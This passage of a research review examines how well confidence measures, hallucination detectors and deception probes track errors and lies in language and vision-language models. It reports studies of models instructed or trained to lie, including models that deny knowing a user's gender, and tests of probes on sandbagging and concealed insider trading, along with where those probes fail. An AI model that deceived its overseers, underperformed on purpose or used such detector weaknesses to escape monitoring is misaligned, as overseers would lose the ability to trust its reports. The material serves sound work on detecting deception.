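Chen and colleagues tested only training-free detectors, on object hallucinations in captions. Trained detectors such as HALP and FaithSCAN need the same controls.

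### Why a high pooled AUROC is not metacognitive sensitivity

The pairs of right and wrong answers behind an AUROC often come from quite different questions. A detector can then score well just by recognising the hard ones, like the monitor that flags every "yes" about a fork. Let $\pi_s^{-}$ be the share of all wrong answers that come from group $s$, and $\pi_r^{+}$ the share of all right answers that come from group $r$. If $A_{sr}$ is the chance that a wrong answer from $s$ gets a higher score than a right answer from $r$, then

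$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{s,r}\pi_s^{-}\,\pi_r^{+}\,A_{sr}$$

Only the terms with $s=r$ compare answers to similar questions.

Suppose two equally large groups of questions have error rates of 47% and 7%, roughly the highest and lowest rates among the kinds of question in HALP's collection. A detector gives every question in the hard group the same score and every question in the easy group a lower one. It cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within either group, so its AUROC there is 0.5. But the hard group contains 87% of the wrong answers and only 36% of the right ones, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. About 60% of the pairs of right and wrong answers used to calculate this figure compare a hard question with an easy one.

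HALP's results show signs of this effect. The probe's average AUROC was 0.87 over all questions, higher than in any of the eight subject areas that Kogilathota and colleagues report separately. It did best on attribute recognition, with an average of 0.86, where the models hallucinated in 7% of their answers. On questions about time and video, where the models hallucinated in 47% of their answers and users would have needed the probe most, it averaged 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The figures for the smaller areas are less certain because those areas contain few questions, and 0.86 within one area is still a good result.

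A second set of HALP probes reads only the average output of the vision encoder, before the question has entered the model. These probes receive no information about the claim, so they cannot detect a conflict between it and the picture. Their AUROC still averaged 0.69 and reached 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that some models encode perceptual failures early. A simpler explanation is that the probes distinguish diagrams, film frames and holiday photographs, which come from benchmarks of different difficulty.

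They also split the questions randomly into training and test sets, with the same proportions of error types in each. Unless all questions about a picture were in the same set, the probes could also have learned which pictures tend to lead to errors.

A system that recognises hard questions could use that ability to decide when to ask a person for help. But a teacher who has marked last year's exams can also tell which questions are hard, without seeing the new answers. Metacognitive sensitivity concerns the particular answer the system has just given. Word position in a caption is another proxy for difficulty.

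To get closer to measuring metacognitive sensitivity, researchers can compare "yes" answers about lamps only with each other, then compare the detector with the token-probability score $D$ on the same pictures.

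## Confidence tests: how well models judge their own answers

The best-controlled M-ratios for AI models come from text tasks with two possible answers, where $d'$ has a clear meaning. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three such tasks. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They gave each answer with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 sentences, and the other two used 10,000 each.

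| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
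| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1. DeepSeek's M-ratio of 0.65 means that its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only as well as an ideal observer with 65% of DeepSeek's $d'$ would. The ratings therefore give no sign that the models had evidence they didn't use in their answers.

AUROC2 and the M-ratio sometimes rank results differently. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio, because the first task was easier. A model can also have a respectable M-ratio without giving useful ratings. On the last task, Mistral had an M-ratio of 0.69 but an AUROC2 of 0.55, barely better than guessing, probably because it used only two of the five ratings for nearly all its answers. The M-ratio adjusts for where a model puts its cut-offs between ratings,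 but a user who sees only the ratings can't make that adjustment.

Even an M-ratio of 0.90 would not show that a model examines its own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model's confidence can track its accuracy even if it is based only on evidence about the question. For example, a model can report low confidence on a sentence with mixed wording simply because such sentences are hard to classify. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that models genuinely monitor themselves, and their study excludes hallucinations.

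They also measured how far a warning about risk moves the criterion. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's criterion was −1.43 when the prompt called one answer risky and 0.77 when it called the other risky. DeepSeek's criterion on the first task moved only from 0.14 to 0.31. One sentence in a prompt can therefore move a model's criterion by about two standard deviations, although one of the warnings also changed GPT-5's $d'$ on the deleted-word task by 41%.

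### Factual questions and a faulty scorer

Cacioli measured confidence by the likelihood of the answer's tokens instead of asking the model for a rating. Four open models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words), giving 224,000 answers. The July 2026 version of the paper drops the March version's M-ratios because open-ended questions have no present and absent cases. It reports meta-$I$ instead, which is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes.

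| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC2, TriviaQA | meta-I, TriviaQA | meta-I, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 47.8% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B (instruct) | 58.4% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Confidence removed between 9% and 30% of the uncertainty, and removed about half as much on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Cacioli describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both datasets, but Mistral's figure is lower on Natural Questions.

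Earlier versions had reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. This result came largely from the program that marked the answers, which often missed a correct answer inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. Correcting the marking raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved its confidence from the most informative of the four models to third. The inverse relationship between accuracy and informativeness, which had been perfect, weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. Type-2 measures depend on which answers are marked wrong, so a marking error that differs between models can look like a difference in self-knowledge.

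The discarded M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative widths of the evidence curves. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) still cites the old finding that AUROC and the M-ratio rank the models in opposite orders. In the corrected data, meta-$I$ and AUROC2 rank them in the same order.

### What the rating scale changes

The choice of scale also complicates asking a model to rate its confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; first titled *Rescaling confidence*) tested six models on different confidence scales, using questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 as its confidence for 68% of its answers.

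| Model | M-ratio, 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale, which gave every model its highest M-ratio. But their ratios are not comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean, because Dai and Wang calculate both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from how often right and wrong answers received high confidence. Cacioli gave up the M-ratio because of this circularity. Dividing each meta-$d'$ on the 0–100 scale by its M-ratio gives a $d'$ between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. Since this $d'$ hardly changes with accuracy, dividing by it does not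 correct for how well the models did the task.

The cut-off between high and low confidence may also explain part of the scale effect. Dai and Wang convert every rating to a number between 0 and 1, and one of their two cut-offs is 0.9. A rating of 95 is above that cut-off on the 0–100 scale, but on the 60–100 scale it becomes 0.875 and counts as low confidence. A model that usually answered 95 on both scales would therefore seem worse at judging its own answers on the second. AUROC would be a better way to compare scales because it needs no cut-off.

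Gemini was right in 79% of the cases where it rated its confidence at 100, compared with 78% overall, so its most common rating carried almost no information. If we pool the three datasets, these figures allow an AUROC of at most 0.57, but the paper reports an average of 0.79, which is hard to explain. The finding that models mostly give a few round numbers as ratings is more reliable than the exact ratios.

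### Which visual tasks a model expects to fail

A VLM can also misjudge how well it sees. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested whether 27 open and six commercial models could predict their own accuracy. The researchers described a kind of task, such as counting or reading text, showed the model two examples, and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right. They compared these predictions with the models' results on 12,855 questions.

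On average, the open models predicted they would get 84% of answers right, but they got 72% right. The strongest commercial models underestimated their accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so by 18 points. When Kim and Moon compared the kinds of task in pairs, the open models' predictions identified the harder one in 52% of cases, about the rate of guessing. The average accuracy of the other models identified it in 94% of cases, because tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the others.

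Most models overestimated how much blur would reduce their accuracy. They often predicted zero, although guessing would still get some multiple-choice questions right. But 22 of the 27 open models underestimated the effect of having more objects to count, expecting to count 21 to 50 objects about as accurately as one to three.

A model that knows that small text is hard for everyone does not necessarily know anything about itself. To remove this shared difficulty, Kim and Moon predicted a model's accuracy $a_k$ on each kind of task $k$ from the other models' average, using a straight-line fit. They did the same for its stated predictions $p_k$ and correlated what was left over:

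$$r = \mathrm{corr}\big(a_k-\hat a_k,\; p_k-\hat p_k\big)$$

Here $\hat a_k$ and $\hat p_k$ are the fitted values. A model that knows only the shared difficulty scores about zero.

| Signal | Average r, open models |
|---|---|
| Prediction before answering | +0.12 |
| Confidence stated after each answer | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 |

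The interval for the first figure includes zero. A model's answer probability, the average probability it gives to its own replies, did better without using any information about which replies were right. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions gave −0.01, so the signal was specific to the model.

This is good evidence that token probabilities contain information about a model's particular weaknesses that its stated predictions lack. However, the evidence is about kinds of task rather than individual answers, and a model can estimate its overall counting accuracy well without being able to identify which of its counts are wrong. Each correlation is also based on only 11 kinds of task, so the figures for single models, such as GPT-6 Luna's +0.78, are uncertain. Kim and Moon also asked about resistance to hallucination, but left it out of the scores because their questions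 on it did not rank the models reliably.

### Can training teach self-knowledge?

Kim and Moon trained three of the open models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of training. The models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points before training and were within about two points of it afterwards. But they correctly identified the harder of two unfamiliar kinds of task in only 48% to 68% of cases.

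For one of the three, GLM-4.6V-Flash, $r$ rose from about 0 to +0.36 after training on its own accuracy. When Kim and Moon trained it on a different model's accuracy instead, $r$ rose to +0.40. The improvement therefore did not depend on the model's own record, and it is not evidence that the model learned its particular weaknesses.

Park and colleagues had more success with single facts and text-only models. They asked each model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for a correct answer and one for correctly stating whether it knew. Training creates many slightly altered copies of the model and moves its weights towards the copies that earn more points.

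During training, type-2 $d'$ in five small models rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Commercial models without this training scored 0.68 (Gemini 3 Flash), 0.94 (GPT-5.2) and 0.95 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Unlike M-ratios, these values are not corrected for accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 36% to 51% during training, so its scores before and after training are based on different sets of errors. AUROC2 rose to about 0.75 in the three Qwen models.

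They also tested whether the models had only learned which questions are generally hard. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of a set of facts about invented events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia only. On the invented facts, type-2 $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. A general sense of difficulty could not reveal which invented facts this model had learned. The model may have recognised the wording of familiar questions instead of checking whether it could produce the answers, but that recognition would still be information about its own training.

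Training can therefore improve a text model's reports about which facts it has learned. It is less clear whether training could also help a vision-language model flag a false "yes" about a lamp, because the relevant evidence is in a new picture rather than in facts the model has or hasn't learned.

### Confidence in answers about pictures

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. Two small models were asked to identify dishes in 100 food photographs, both in their original form and after Ferdous blurred, darkened, compressed or otherwise degraded them. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In most conditions, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at about chance level, while token probability usually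 reached an AUROC above 0.9.

Most of those high figures are based on very few mistakes. On the clean photographs the model made one error in 100, so the AUROC of 0.92 depends only on where that one answer ranked. The strongest glare allows a slightly better comparison because the model made 13 errors. There, the AUROC was 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence. In the darkest pictures, where the model made 78 errors, token probability fell to 0.62 and stated confidence scored 0.68. The title's claim that the models "know" therefore has the least support in the darkest pictures, where there are enough errors to test it.

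Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) come closer to classical psychophysics in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They generated pictures and controlled exactly how strongly the evidence in each favoured one of two answers, for example by setting the difference in contrast between two patches. For each level of evidence, they made many versions that differed only in irrelevant details. This variation replaces the random noise in human perception, because a VLM gives the same logits each time it receives the same picture.

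One study measured confidence as the gap between the logits of the two possible answers. Among pictures of equal difficulty, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more often right when the gap was larger. As the evidence became stronger, the gap grew for right answers and shrank for wrong ones. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern, since strong evidence leads to an error only if noise pushes it just past the criterion. The pattern appeared in nearly every combination of task and model the study tested, including Gemini Flash 3.

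The logit gap behaved much like the single quantity $x$ that the theory assumes, at least for simple judgements. This supports using token probability as the baseline for a mismatch signal. The results were less clear for questions about whether an object existed in a blurred computer-generated scene. The gap and the amount of blur together still predicted errors better than blur alone, but the gap did not shrink for wrong answers as the scenes became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues draw no conclusion from this, because blur removes information without favouring either answer.

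### A study of vision-language models that do not answer in text

In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025) fitted meta-$d'$ to CLIP, ALIGN, SigLIP and MetaCLIP, which they call VLMs. These models match pictures with captions and do not write answers. The models classified images, and confidence was the highest class probability. A program used each model's recent meta-$d'$ and current confidence to decide which of two models to trust.

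Over the full run, the chosen answers were 0.1 to 1.0 points more accurate than those of the better single model. The program estimated meta-$d'$ from the previous 100 images. One of the models answered about 98% of the images correctly, so each estimate included only about two of its errors, far too few to measure how well confidence identifies them. The study provides almost no evidence on whether a model that answers in text can detect its own hallucinations.

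### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that fits meta-$d'$ to an internal mismatch signal on questions about object presence. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* calculates $d'$ and the criterion from yes/no answers, but does not measure how well confidence tracks the accuracy of those answers. The parts of a suitable experiment already exist, and most of the work would be combining them.

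POPE's yes/no format would suit a confidence test. Its questions cover both present and absent objects, and the format avoids the effect of word position that Chen and colleagues found in captions. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), the extended version has 27,000 questions, half of them about present objects. They cover only 1,500 pictures, so the error estimates have to treat all the questions about one picture as a group.

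The questions should also vary in difficulty, so that the model's answers vary. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) adds simulated fog or murky water to COCO photographs at eight levels of visibility. It records token probability and stated confidence for each question, with blank and shuffled pictures as controls. A monitor needs a separate fit at each level, so that it cannot succeed just by detecting the fog.

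The number of false yes answers limits the precision. In the earlier worked example, the model said yes to 90% of present objects and 30% of absent ones. If a mismatch signal had an M-ratio of 1.15 at those rates, a cut-off that catches 60% of the false yes answers would wrongly flag about 14% of the true ones, compared with 18% for the ideal monitor. Detecting this difference four times out of five takes roughly 2,000 questions about present objects and 2,000 about absent ones at each level, which gives about 600 false yes answers, or an average of 150 for each of four confidence levels.

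A newer model that says yes to only 8% of absent objects would need about 7,500 absent-object questions to make 600 such errors. Servajean and Servajean's 10,000 to 20,000 trials per estimate are therefore a realistic guide. The fit for no answers has the same problem, because a model with a 90% hit rate wrongly says no to only 200 of 2,000 present objects. That fit needs about 6,000 present-object questions to reach 600 errors.

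The researchers should fit the yes and no answers separately and estimate the widths of the two evidence curves. They could do this by telling the model that the objects are rare in some runs and common in others, as long as $d'$ stays the same.

They would then score several signals on the same answers, where the model always chooses the more probable word. The baseline is $D$, the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

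| Signal | How to obtain it | What it would mean if it beat D on the yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken confidence | Ask after the answer, on a scale with few levels | The model can report evidence that its answer did not use |
| Training-free mismatch score | Apply a fixed formula to the image tokens | The hidden states contain evidence that the answer did not use |
| Trained probe | Train it on other pictures and other objects | The same, unless the probe has learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong |

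Comparing only answers about the same object would remove much of that last problem. When the model states its confidence in words, the researchers should also repeat the confidence question without the image. If the ratings stay the same, they come from the question and answer, not from a second look at the image.

If the probe beats $D$ but spoken confidence does not, the model contains evidence against its claim, but it neither used that evidence in its answer nor reported it when asked. This is what most people mean when they describe a hallucination as seeing one thing and saying another. If spoken confidence also beats $D$, the model can express the doubt, and the simplest remedy is to ask for it. If no signal beats $D$, the false "yes" probably reflects weak evidence or a low threshold for answering "yes", and a lie detector would have little to detect.

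## Tests of lie detectors on language models, and what they bear on hallucination

Researchers have tested several lie detectors for language models, mainly on text-only models told or trained to lie. A mismatch signal in a vision-language model would need to pass similar tests to count as a lie detector. It would also need to avoid flagging honest mistakes, which few of these tests measure.

### How a deception probe is trained

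Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in early 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works. The researchers feed the model simple factual statements as if it had written them. Each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They drop the last five tokens, so a statement may break off at "The blue whale is the", before it has become true or false. A logistic regression then learns to tell from the hidden states which instruction the model received. When the model later writes an answer of $T$ tokens, the probe's weights $w$ give it the score

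$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top h_t^l$$

The researchers usually set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

Because the words are the same after both instructions, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's state. It is meant to detect an intention to deceive, whether or not the statement is false, so an honest mistake should get a low score. But the training data contain no honest mistakes, so the probe is never trained to score them low.

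The original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests of behaviors such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on evaluations. On a role-playing test, it reportedly caught 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, traced the 96% figure to an error in the released code, which set the threshold on the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold set as the original paper describes, the probe caught 73.2%. The error did not affect the AUROCs.

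Even without such an error, a probe with a high AUROC can miss many deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified claims. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The agent was a Gemini model, but the probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed the agent's transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to the agent's internal representations and could only have detected deception that another model can recognise from the text.

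### Different lies need different probes

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on Gemma 2 9B with ten collections of deceptive and honest answers. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

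They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Using a single pair of instructions, chosen on separate examples, raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Using the best pair for each collection raised it to 0.797, but they chose those pairs after seeing the test results, so that figure partly reflects luck.

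Probes trained and tested on the same collection did far better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Each collection therefore contains something that separates its lies from its honest answers, but that difference may be specific to the setting and have little to do with lying. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to choose a probe for the kind of deception they are worried about. That advice is hard to follow for hallucination, because nobody has a collection of verified lies about pictures to use in choosing a probe.

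### Checking that the model believes otherwise

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) distinguishes lies from hallucinations, many of which it describes as honest mistakes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for often confusing a lack of knowledge with deception.

Training a model to say false things doesn't ensure that it is lying when it says them. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green, which may have come to believe this or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. In either case the model isn't lying, so a detector is right not to flag the statement, but the benchmark counts this as a failure. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

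Errors in the answer key cause the same problem. Liars' Bench, a collection from 2025, includes hazardous multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly in harmless contexts and wrongly in a harmful one. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key, it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The checking model makes mistakes too, so these figures are only rough estimates of how many labels are wrong.

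They therefore trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some of these models treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Their written reasoning includes both the belief and the plan to deny it. The researchers had trained the models on such reasoning, so stating the belief could have been a reflex. To check, they set new tasks that made the belief relevant without mentioning it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models used the trained gender in 60% of such tasks for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one, compared with 49% for the male version of an earlier model of this type. These rates should not be expected to reach 100%, because a translator can often avoid indicating gender.

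Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that some method can expose. Their choice of method also favours detectors that read the model's reasoning.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

The first test of the detectors used 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Each model was given trivia questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, this time after one of 64 instructions that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. One detector, the judge GPT-5.5 Pro, read the whole transcript, including any written reasoning. It improved partly because it had more text to read from some models. It scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on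 Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which rank low in capability and write no separate reasoning.

The table compares how well the other three detectors perform on instructed lies and on lies by the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained | AUROC, instructed → trained |
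|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe (the 2025 design) | Hidden states during the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Hidden state when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, helped by the way the researchers had verified the beliefs.

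The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 (a $d'$ of about 0.95) means that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about three times in four. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because its threshold was set using ordinary requests and did not suit these conversations. A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but setting it requires labelled lies from the model being tested.

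To find out whether the training or the type of lie caused the drop, the researchers told a Qwen 3.5 27B that had not been fine-tuned to hide the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 and the Apollo probe 0.50. The Apollo probe therefore failed on this kind of denial with or without fine-tuning, while the Did-You-Lie probe failed only after fine-tuning. Nobody tells a VLM to report lamps that are not there, so its tendency to do so must come from training. If such a claim were a lie, it would be more like the trained lies, on which the probes did badly, than the instructed ones.

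### Catching lies by knowing the answer

In July 2026, 19 teams entered detectors in a competition called Aletheia's Quest, which used models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI led for most of the month and finished second on the public leaderboard. The organisers' baseline probes had average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64. EleutherAI's method reached 0.926 without using the models' internal signals and 0.945 with some of them added.

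The method relied on a judge, the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, which first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. A second step split the reply into separate claims, and the judge then decided whether the reply was honest. Its instructions were to call a reply deceptive "if ANY single claim is confidently stated yet false", so every confident hallucination counts as deception. The method did well because most of the lies concerned facts that the judge could check. EleutherAI itself asks how far this counts as lie detection.

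A further experiment shows how such a judge can succeed without any evidence of lying. The team picked 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time, and paired all of them with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The small Qwen judge's own ability to answer the question correctly predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so they tend to know the answers to the same questions.

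A second vision-language model could catch a false "yes" about a lamp by checking the answer against the photograph, but that would not show that the first model had registered the lamp's absence.

EleutherAI also ran five linear probes on a wide range of test sets. Each probe did very well on some sets but scored lies significantly lower than honest answers on at least one.

### Misleading without a false statement

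Some detectors look for falsehood instead of intent. A truth probe learns to separate true statements from false ones, so it can flag answers that a model represents as false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether such probes also catch replies that mislead without being false. For instance, a model asked what a hippopotamus eats could choose a true statement about the prey of African predators, which suggests that hippos hunt. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B could both pick such replies when told to, and did so more often when given two examples.

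Berger then ran 97 sets of prepared replies through three models and recorded what the probes flagged. Some probes were trained on bare statements and others on statements given as answers to questions.

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading replies flagged | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
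| Gemma 2 9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The dialogue probes flagged more of the misleading replies and fewer of the honest ones. They may have been detecting irrelevance rather than deception, because many of the misleading replies don't answer the question. Adding honest but irrelevant replies would test this. The models had not written any of these replies, so the probes were responding to properties of the text and not to anything a model was trying to do.

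Like a truth probe, a mismatch signal cannot detect misleading omissions. A caption that describes everything in a photograph of a car except its cracked windscreen may mislead a buyer, but it contains no claim that conflicts with the image.

### Fiction, invention and honest mistakes

According to Natarajan and colleagues, earlier tests found that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play. In one such test from 2024, on Mistral-7B, a similar probe gave high deception scores to short stories, correct code and simple reasoning. It also gave high scores when the model made up answers about things that do not exist, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion". The probe seemed to respond whenever the model was doing something other than recalling a fact. Asking about an invented potion is close to asking for fiction, and the gap between invented and factual answers was smaller for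 more ordinary questions, such as who painted a given picture. Still, a high score from a probe that responds this way to invention cannot show that a hallucination is a lie.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, made a stricter comparison by holding the words constant. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model responds to hazardous questions by saying it does not know the answer, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this part are denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. The researchers therefore looked separately at replies that used exactly the same sentence, of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

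A role-play direction is the average hidden state of a model playing deceptive characters minus that of the same model playing honest ones. On the identical sentences, the three main role-play directions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen, and hardly better on Gemma. On Mistral, one of the three scored above the range of the random directions. The role-play directions had mostly been tracking the wording of a denial.

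A different direction worked better. The researchers used 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 whose answers nobody could know, and inserted the same denial after each. They then took the difference between the average hidden states:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{knows}} - \bar h_{\text{cannot know}}$$

This detector separated lies from identical honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. It is the closest of the text-based detectors here to a mismatch signal. It measures whether the model knows the answer, so it can detect a lie only when someone already knows that the reply is a denial. The researchers wrote the denials, so the direction contains no information about intent. A model that had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it might get the same score as one that hid it.

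Detection rates were also low at strict thresholds. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest answers, all six detectors they compared caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

### A shift of the mean

The signal that probes use to detect hallucinations in text has a fairly simple form. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran factual and hallucinated texts from three datasets through three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The shift is $\delta = \mu_1-\mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average hidden states for factual and hallucinated texts. Scoring each text only by its position along $\delta$ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A logistic regression on the full hidden state reached 0.952, so this one direction provides about three quarters of the regression's improvement over guessing. More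 complicated detectors did no better than the regression.

When the researchers removed $\delta$ from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499. They take this as proof that the shift is necessary, but the result follows almost automatically from the method. Removing the direction leaves

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta\,\delta^\top}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,h, \qquad \mu_1'-\mu_0' = \delta-\delta = 0$$

Both groups then have the same average, so any linear probe gives them the same average score. The probe's AUROC must therefore be close to 0.5 whatever the signal was, unless the two score distributions have very different shapes. The evidence that the signal is mostly a shift comes from the comparison between 0.834 and 0.952.

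A shift in the mean hidden state is weak evidence about honesty, because lies, mistakes, fiction and unfamiliar words could all cause one. The models in this study were also reading supplied texts when the researchers recorded their states, so they were neither lying nor making mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that the shifts for different datasets were roughly at right angles to one another, so a direction learned from one kind of hallucination may be useless for detecting another. They limit their conclusions to paired examples of this sort.

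### Probes and lies about pictures

A search of papers up to December 2026 found no study that measured how well a deception probe works on a VLM's own false claims about images. In the closest work, *Why Representation Engineering Works*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) told Idefics2-8B to describe photographs as an honest or a dishonest person and derived an honesty direction from the difference. In their example, a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the honesty score fell where the dishonest description exaggerated the bridge's length or named the wrong material. These are mostly errors about facts the model had learned, not about what the photograph shows. The paper gives illustrations without error rates and does not test hallucinations that the model produced without being told to be dishonest.

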